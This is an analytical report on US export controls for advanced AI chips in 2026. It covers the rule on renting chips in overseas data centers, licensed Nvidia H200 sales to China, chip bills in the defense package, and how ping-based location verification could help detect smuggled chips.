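BIS has a strong legal basis for applying the rule to new shipments, because it is licensing the sale of a chip according to what the buyer will do with it, as it has since 2022 for processors going into Chinese supercomputers. The rule is harder to justify for chips already abroad, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware that has not moved.

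That argument doesn't help much with services that were running before November 19. An operator that continues such a service hasn't exported or changed anything, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. That may be why BIS threatens "future export restrictions" rather than a fine, since it can certainly refuse to let an operator have more chips.

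BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the question by letting the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted a new power if it already had one. BIS could answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, because express wording is easier to defend in court. Unless both chambers pass the bill, alone or as part of another, before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

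A court may not rule on any of this soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's work from the general law that companies use to challenge federal rules. The question is most likely to reach a court when BIS penalizes someone, and operators that depend on American chips have little reason to risk a penalty to get a ruling.

The rule's origin is also unusual. In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

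### The exception for American soil

A Chinese company can still rent computing power from a data center in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in a US data center have not left the country. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover them.

Treating American and foreign data centers differently fits poorly with the rule's purpose. BIS is worried that Chinese companies will train advanced models and use them for weapons or cyberattacks, and a model trained in Virginia is as useful for that as one trained in Johor, Malaysia. US investigators can demand records from an American data center without asking another government, and secretly moving its servers to Shenzhen would be an export violation. Those differences make diversion less of a worry, but section 744.24 is about access. The rule may steer Chinese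 customers from Asian operators to American ones, and Malaysian officials and companies will probably notice.

### Finding out who is logged in

Shipping creates customs records, but a rental creates mainly contracts, invoices and login records, nearly all held by the operator. BIS had about a dozen officers abroad in 2025, and they are trained to trace goods. A Chinese company could rent through a Singapore reseller with a local director, and an officer at the data center would see only the reseller's name.

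Host governments don't know much either. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it did not yet have details of operators' China-based customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The ministry plans to require data centers to report their electricity use and the number of chips they import that are under US controls. A broader data-center bill is due in parliament in 2027. Days after the US rule took effect, the ministry had still not issued an official notice, because it was seeking clarification from Washington.

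Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, thought the lack of data was understandable because Malaysia had not previously required operators to disclose their customers, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. He singled out colocation, in which a landlord provides the building and power and the tenant brings its own servers, because the landlord may not know who ultimately uses the machines. YTL says the rule doesn't affect its colocation services. That is plausible, since the rule applies to whoever holds the chips, and YTL's tenants hold them. If so, YTL has no clear duty to ask who is using a tenant's machines, although it is the company best able to see whether they are busy.

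Banks and investors may enforce the rule more quickly than officials can. In late November, right after BIS put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, DayOne told lenders that it would end its contracts with the company within 90 days. People familiar with DayOne's plans said it would also have to cut all ties with Megaspeed to revive its plan to list on the US stock market. Bridge Data Centres had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site in February, months before the new rule existed. These cases show how landlords react when the United States names a company, but they don't show that landlords will search for tenants nobody has named.

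Cutting off a tenant also raises the question of what happens to its servers. Speedmatrix pledged its equipment to Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that financed it. If Apex tried to collect, transferring the servers to it would require a license, which Apex would almost certainly not get because BIS put it on the Entity List along with Megaspeed.

### What it costs operators in allied countries

Even a German or Japanese operator that has never dealt with China has to prove that it hasn't. Katten advises data centers to screen the owners of their customers, write bans on prohibited use and resale into contracts, secure audit rights, and track how much computing power each group of customers gets across all linked sites. It also advises lenders to check for export risk before financing a data center. Existing contracts often give the operator no right to ask a customer about its own customers,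 so companies will have to renegotiate them, and some customers will refuse because of their own privacy laws or trade secrets.

In the rule's defense, the threshold spares most of this market. A restaurant chain or a small software company with Chinese owners will not rent 758 H100s, and an operator can avoid reaching the threshold by capping any one group of covered customers well below that number. BIS could do more for small operators by publishing a standard form for customer checks, so that a data center in Lyon knows what a dealer in California will accept. It could also say that an operator may continue past February 17 while its application is pending.

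Operators that built their business on Chinese demand face a real loss, and February 17 is close. The size of the loss will depend on who else wants the space. Tan expects more scrutiny and some delayed projects in Malaysia but no fundamental change in demand. When Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed, it gave all 68.4 megawatts to Zenlayer, a cloud company from Los Angeles. Because Zenlayer is American, it can now bring chips into Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian tenant would need.

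## Licensed sales of the Nvidia H200 to China

In 2026 the US government approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip introduced in 2023, for use in China. The same year, it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, but according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*, it has more high-bandwidth memory and can process data faster.

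### From presumed denial to conditional sale

President Trump had already allowed chip sales in exchange for money once, with the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the export limits for China. His administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, but Jensen Huang persuaded him to lift the ban in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025). The government did not put the payment into a regulation that summer, and the deal stalled because China reportedly banned the H20 over security risks and Nvidia stopped making it.

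On December 8, 2025, less than six weeks after his summit with Xi Jinping in Busan, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). BIS implemented the announcement on January 15, 2026, with a rule that replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at 36,000.

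The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia cannot send H200s to China straight from the factory in Taiwan. The presumption also still applies to Chinese companies' sites abroad. ByteDance could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing, but would almost certainly be refused the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, where US officials could inspect them more easily.

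### What the seller must certify

An application gets case-by-case review only if the seller certifies that it meets a list of conditions, or commits to supply that certification before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies.

| Condition | What it guards against | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau get no more than half the computing power that US customers have received from the same chip | China overtaking American buyers | The seller's shipment figures |
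| No delay to American orders, and no loss of factory capacity for them | Americans waiting behind Chinese customers | The seller's supply data |
| An independent US laboratory tests every shipment before export | A faster chip leaving under the license | The laboratory's certificate |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no Entity List parties, in person or remotely | Chips serving the Chinese armed forces | The seller's confirmation and the buyer's account of its customer checks |
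| A list of intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other places | Hidden remote users | Names from the buyer |
| Limits on sharing models trained on the chips | A barred user getting the results without using the chips | The seller's assurance, obtained through the buyer if necessary |
| Physical security at the site | Theft or resale | A description |

The volume limit is cumulative. If American customers had bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could sell China up to 500,000. The limit discourages companies from making chips only for the Chinese market, like the H20, because such chips would have an allowance of zero. Each model has its own limit, so AMD's sales of the MI325X don't reduce Nvidia's H200 allowance.

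The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch. Its certificate covers how fast the chips are but not who will use them.

The rule does not mention the 25 percent payment. The government collects it as a tariff, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes as a parallel measure with the same performance thresholds. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, so they become imports and the importer owes the tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff is legally safer than the fee Trump announced. The payment does nothing to prevent misuse and gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

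### What reached China

The ten approved companies include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing was less willing than Washington to allow the sales. By January 13, when BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said that China was rejecting the H200, according to Roy (2026) in Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

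By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure may include Hopper chips other than the H200. At about $28,000 each, the price implied by Alan Hsu's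 plea agreement, $2.4 billion would buy about 86,000 chips. That is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each and suggests that most of the chips in Hong Kong were not among that quarter's sales.

Kress gave no reason for the halt. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The timing supports her view, since Huang had resigned five days earlier. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop sending more chips, because hundreds of thousands were stuck at the border. The halt was Nvidia's decision, and BIS did not withdraw the January policy.

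Beijing's refusal has so far limited China's gains more than the US conditions have. Measured by TPP, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The Hong Kong chips would increase China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimates it, by about 30 percent. If each of the ten approved companies received 10,000 chips, the increase would be about 5 percent.

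### Checking conditions inside China

The volume limits and laboratory tests apply before export, and BIS can check compliance using records in the United States. Enforcing the conditions on use depends mainly on what the buyer tells the seller. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the certifications by any methods it deemed appropriate, but the rule does not require an inspection after delivery or regular reports from the buyer.

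Even if Beijing cooperated fully and a US officer found all 10,000 H200s at an Alibaba data center, the count would not show who had used them, as with rented chips in Malaysia. Usage is recorded in job records and customer accounts, which the operator controls and could edit. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

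Licensed H200s could give the Chinese military more computing power even if the buyer kept honest records and met every license condition. A cloud company could move its shopping and advertising work onto the H200s, then use the Huawei chips this frees for a military customer. A limit on the total number of chips reduces this risk, but an inspection cannot detect the substitution because it breaks no rule.

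The conditions on trained models are even harder to enforce. If a buyer runs a cloud service, neither it nor its cloud customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that bars Alibaba from publishing a version of Qwen trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download it, including the Chinese army. BIS could easily see that a model had been published, but it would have to prove which chips were used to train it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. A similar test might show that a model was trained on Hopper chips, but it probably could not tell a licensed H200 from a smuggled H100.

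Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. For a chip licensed for sale to China, location matters less than how the chip is used. Chinese regulators have asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors. Nvidia denies that they could, but buyers in China are still unlikely to accept software that reports what their chips are doing.

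If BIS learns of a violation, it can still refuse more licenses or put the buyer on the Entity List. That threat is weaker when Beijing is discouraging purchases. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters that BIS can also penalize a seller for a false certification. Nvidia therefore has a reason to question its customers closely, but little ability to check their answers.

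### The dispute over selling

Huang told analysts in 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia, growing 50 percent a year, and was home to about half of the world's AI researchers. He argued that if those researchers build on American chips, American technology can become the global standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar case for the January rule, saying in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

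The other half of the argument is that the controls give Huawei a protected home market. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, calls this the strongest argument against the bills in Congress. But Beijing has itself protected Huawei's market by restricting both the H20 and the H200. American sales cannot make China dependent on American chips if its government limits those sales to prevent dependence. Washington also weakened its own case by blocking the H20 in April 2025 and allowing it again within months, since few governments would build an industry on such an unreliable supplier.

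Supporters could add that legal sales take business from smugglers and give BIS the buyers' names, but this applies only to buyers who would settle for an H200. The servers in the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases included B200s and B300s, which are much faster and are not covered by any license.

Opponents argue that every chip sold increases the capabilities of Chinese developers and, through them, the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the sales "bad in the short run and worse in the long run" in a release from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, lobbied senators against the sales in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

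The military harm is hard to measure because nobody outside China knows how much of its armed forces' AI work is held back by a lack of computing power. But this uncertainty is a reason not to sell under the January rule, whose safeguards on military use are the ones BIS is least able to check.

### First call for American buyers

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act in 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have required a license to export advanced chips, with exemptions for certain countries. It was meant to stop sales to countries of concern while American buyers were still waiting for the same chips.

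The measure passed the Senate, but Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill. At the December 3, 2026 hearing, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks then reminded him that he had called the measure "detrimental" to the United States. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment or know the bill's details, Eastland reports.

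Senator Jim Banks (2026) says that the January rule adopted the bill's core principles, and the rule's condition on American orders is very similar to the bill's. However, a president can drop a regulation more easily than a law. Giving American customers priority also does not address the military risk, and the condition is easy to meet once those customers have moved on to newer chips and nobody is waiting for an H200.

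### The AI Overwatch Act

The House version of Banks's next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed license for a sale to China and let it block the sale by joint resolution (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

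Such a vote is a limited check because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

The Senate version that Banks introduced in April 2026 contains no procedure for a blocking vote, but it limits the administration in other ways. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would:

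- end all existing licenses for covered AI chips to buyers from China and other countries of concern;
- deny new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, for which the bill sets no deadline;
- afterward require 30 days' notice to two committees before any license, with the application and a set of certifications;
- ban sales of any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and of most weaker data-center chips above the 3A090 thresholds that first went on sale after January 1, 2026.

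The last provision would make the H200 and MI325X roughly the most powerful chips that could be sold to China. Nvidia could not design a new chip with a TPP of 15,000 for China, although it could still apply to sell the H200.

The certifications might matter more than the notice period. Officials would have to certify that the license has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, even indirectly. Inspectors can establish so little in a Chinese data center that an official who took this requirement seriously would find it very hard to sign. Signing anyway would create a record that Congress could question.

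The bill also loosens some controls. American companies that meet security standards and keep most of their computing power in the United States could ship covered chips to their own data centers outside the arms-embargoed countries without the usual licenses. This resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's system of approved buyers.

### The three bills in the defense package

Lawmakers have attached the AI Overwatch Act to this year's defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the Match Act, on chip-making equipment. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version included all three measures by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

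Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, approved their inclusion in the final package on December 3. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little, but the AI Overwatch Act now bars Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and limits renting chips abroad. Representative Brian Mast, who sponsored the House version, says the White House added provisions on overseas data centers. Trump had not endorsed the bills by early November, though he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

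Also on December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a shell bill, an empty bill that will carry a stopgap funding measure and perhaps the defense bill. Government funding runs out on December 11. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Thune said the text would have to be out that weekend to meet the deadline. The main obstacle is that Democrats want to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reports that negotiators had not settled the wording.

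As of December 4, leaders had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Both chambers must pass the package and Trump must sign it, or Congress must override his veto. The bills will lapse if that does not happen before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, but Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to become speaker of the new House, supports them. The public does not yet know whether the text includes the House's blocking vote or the Senate's cancellation of existing licenses, which could leave the H200s in Hong Kong with no lawful route to their buyers.

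## Chips that report where they are: the Chip Security Act

Of the three chip bills in the defense package, only the Chip Security Act is meant to help officials find smuggled chips. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether a covered AI chip sold abroad has gone to a forbidden country. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

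Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the act in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, is a cosponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Prosecutors had announced the Super Micro charges earlier that month. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that supporters cited those charges and a House report concluding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

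### What the act would require

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March would give Commerce a year to require that every covered chip be "secured by a chip security mechanism" when someone exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques available when the act becomes law. This is looser than Senator Elizabeth Warren's description of the bill's aim, which Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

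Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text at length and compares it with the original bill. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the changes in the deadlines are plain:

| Task for Commerce | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for chips sent abroad | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Write a rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
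| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the study |

If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, exported chips would need a mechanism by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030, if at all.

Lawmakers also loosened the definition of a mechanism. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), called for chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that carry out location verification. A July redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), changed the words to "secured by". The new wording made room for methods that need nothing from the hardware, such as inspections, which can help secure a chip but can't be fitted to one.

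The public debate has centered on three methods of verifying a chip's location, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists as facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip itself. Rehman reads the March text as leaving the choice to Commerce.

Company attestations, or sworn statements about where the chips are, would cost little but be weak safeguards. Smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly gave the company false documents about the end user, and they could just as easily have sworn that the documents were true. The added penalty for swearing falsely might deter a large distributor, but not a shell company that is about to disappear.

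For inspections, the March text calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can move whatever it wants to hide. If Commerce let each exporter choose a method, the companies with the most to hide would probably choose statements or scheduled visits.

The text also leaves open who must report to BIS. Commerce would write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to fix faults. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and a data center, and the duty could fall on any of them. Commerce could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and end user, but the March text does not require it.

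The requirement mostly does not cover chips already abroad, because it applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. An H100 that arrived in Malaysia in 2024 would be covered only if it moved to another country, or got a new user or use.

### From a reply time to a distance

The signal method works by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Transformer calls this delay-based verification, and others call it ping-based, after the "ping" that network engineers send to test a connection. A check has four steps:

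1. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip. Every chip has a different key.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.

Because the number is new each time, a recorded reply can't be reused. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to pass messages on to a chip in Shenzhen, but the signature would still have to come from Shenzhen, and the detour would slow the reply.

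The time gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in ordinary glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong cannot reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds.

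Radio links and hollow-core fiber are faster than ordinary fiber, carrying signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, and a chip in Hong Kong could reply to Singapore in about 17 milliseconds. A regulator would be safer using the vacuum figure, because no signal can travel faster. A reply after 20 milliseconds would rule out a chip in Hong Kong that used ordinary fiber, but not one that used a faster link.

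Errors in the measurement only make a chip look farther away than it is, because the chip needs time to sign the number, cables do not run straight, and busy networks delay messages. A chip in Johor, next door to Singapore, might reply in 5 milliseconds, which puts it within 750 kilometers at the speed of light in a vacuum. On a congested line it might take 30 milliseconds, which would only put it within 4,500 kilometers, a range that includes most of China. A slow reply is therefore not evidence that the chip is in China. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

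How fast a reply has to be depends on how close the landmark is to Chinese territory:

| Landmark server | Nearby Chinese city | Distance | Fastest possible reply, fiber | Fastest possible reply, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Singapore | Sanya, on Hainan island | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Jinghong, in Yunnan | 920 km | 9.2 ms | 6.1 ms |
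| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms |

The time limit for a server in Singapore should therefore be based on the distance to Sanya, which is closer than Hong Kong. The method leaves a comfortable margin in Malaysia but a much smaller one in Taiwan. A chip that took two milliseconds to sign the number would always exceed the vacuum limit in Taipei, even if it were next to the server.

A regulator can narrow down a chip's position by using several landmarks. If a chip replies to both Singapore and Bangkok within 10 milliseconds over ordinary fiber, it must be within 1,000 kilometers of each, in an area around the Malay Peninsula. That area is the size of several countries, which is precise enough for export controls but not for finding a particular warehouse. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My feature, which shows a lost phone on a map,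 but the method is far less precise than that comparison suggests.

### Tests and cost studies

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google's cloud. It gives no accuracy figures, and a demonstration on a machine whose operator cooperates is much easier than checking a million chips behind other companies' firewalls.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. Its researchers put the software update at under a million dollars, Transformer reports, and estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about the price of 450 H100s, though it excludes the staff needed to follow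 up on missing chips, who might cost more than the servers.

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough comparison of ways to locate a chip, *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The paper compares the methods on four criteria: whether others can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and whether officials can repeat it. It covers inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of electronic location.

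In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner says that only physical inspections and the ping method met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning, for example, fell short because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake.

Another method infers a chip's location from the network it is connected to. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are illegal to sell to China, on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Lava spotted them because Nvidia's monitoring software was visible from outside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But Lava could not say where the chips physically were.

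CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how much inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This makes sense because a landmark server can check thousands of chips a day for the same annual cost, while an inspector has to travel to each site. The result depends on the ranges of values that CSET assumed.

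A method could work better than inspections, however, and still not be worth building. CSET called the cost of the ping method "feasible but non-trivial" and wrote that its shortcomings had received too little attention. The system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

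CSET advised BIS to start by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a trial period whether to mandate one. Inspectors would follow up on the leads. CSET also recommended making one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, however often the chip changes hands. Under the March text, Commerce could adopt all of these recommendations or accept paperwork instead.

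### When a chip does not reply

A smuggler has no reason to connect a diverted chip to a landmark server, so most diverted chips would stop replying or never start, and very few would reply from China. The act's reporting rule matters here because it would apply when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. However, a chip that has not been diverted can also fail to reply because it is broken, switched off or behind a firewall.

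In the Super Micro case, monthly location checks could have given an investigator a list of missing chips by June 2025. Many of the servers had allegedly reached China by mid-May, months before the smugglers set up replicas for inspectors. The replicas contained no working chips, so they had no keys and could not have replied to a check. The buyer could have claimed that the servers were still waiting to be installed, but it would have had to keep up that claim for months and for thousands of machines.

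Megaspeed is a harder case, because some of the processors that Nvidia could not find there may be in boxes. Neither a boxed chip nor a chip in Shanghai would report its location, so the missing reports would not distinguish them. BIS could set a deadline for chips to come online, for example 90 days after delivery, and visit any site that missed it, where the officer would at least know which serial numbers to ask for.

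The method would have done little to stop Alan Hsu, because a smuggler who disguises an export, as Hsu did, will not arrange a location check for it. To catch him, Nvidia or BIS would also have had to check chips sold inside the United States.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or working for an intermediary with ties to China. The Speedmatrix servers that reportedly ran for Alibaba would all have correctly reported that they were in Johor. Controlling rented computing requires the separate rule that BIS introduced in November 2026, and a location check can help with that rule only by showing which site a chip is in.

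### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. It launched Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, according to Infobae. Customers installed it by choice, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Nvidia also said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center processors. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

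CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report based on an article in The Register, describes how Nvidia's software works. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each data-center processor at the factory. Once the machine is running, the software collects readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. The processor signs the readings with its certificate, and the software sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia or BIS can then compare the result with where the chip is supposed to be.

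That description leaves open whether Nvidia's server measures the delay itself or relies on the customer's software to report it. The signature proves which chip sent a reading, but does not by itself prove that the reading is true. With a dishonest owner, the distance limit is therefore reliable only if someone else measures the delay.

The new requirement also does not cover American neoclouds, large general cloud companies, or banks and universities that run their own chips. It may not cover distributors either, such as Flying Tiger, the Taiwanese buyer and server trading firm whose servers allegedly went to China. The tool covered 100,000 processors in November, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported.

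In its announcement, Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits". A customer can show the results to an auditor, but Nvidia did not promise to report a customer whose chips go missing. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Otherwise, Nvidia would be checking the customers who pay it, and the Taiwanese prosecutors' case against one of its managers illustrates this problem.

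### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technology with Nvidia's representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

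Foster is a cosponsor recalling private conversations, so his account alone is not conclusive. But Nvidia now requires some of its customers to run location software, which would be odd if the software did not work. The description "potentially infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. The act would also apply to AMD's chips, which Foster's account does not cover.

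The complaint that location checks are untested is fairer. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of its processors are in service in approved countries, so Fleet Intelligence covers at most half a percent of them. No one has published results from a system that checks chips on that scale when owners want to cheat.

The industry also objected in 2025 to the deadline, then 180 days, because a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, describes several kinds of check that could be in place in about a year, the deadline in the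 March text. That text requires only techniques that are feasible when the act passes, so it would not force a redesign.

Older chips are a practical difficulty. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia expected to offer location verification first on its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The demonstration on the H100, a Hopper chip, suggests that location verification can work on that generation. But an owner has to install the software, and nobody can make the holder of a smuggled H100 in China do so.

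### Back doors, privacy and tampering

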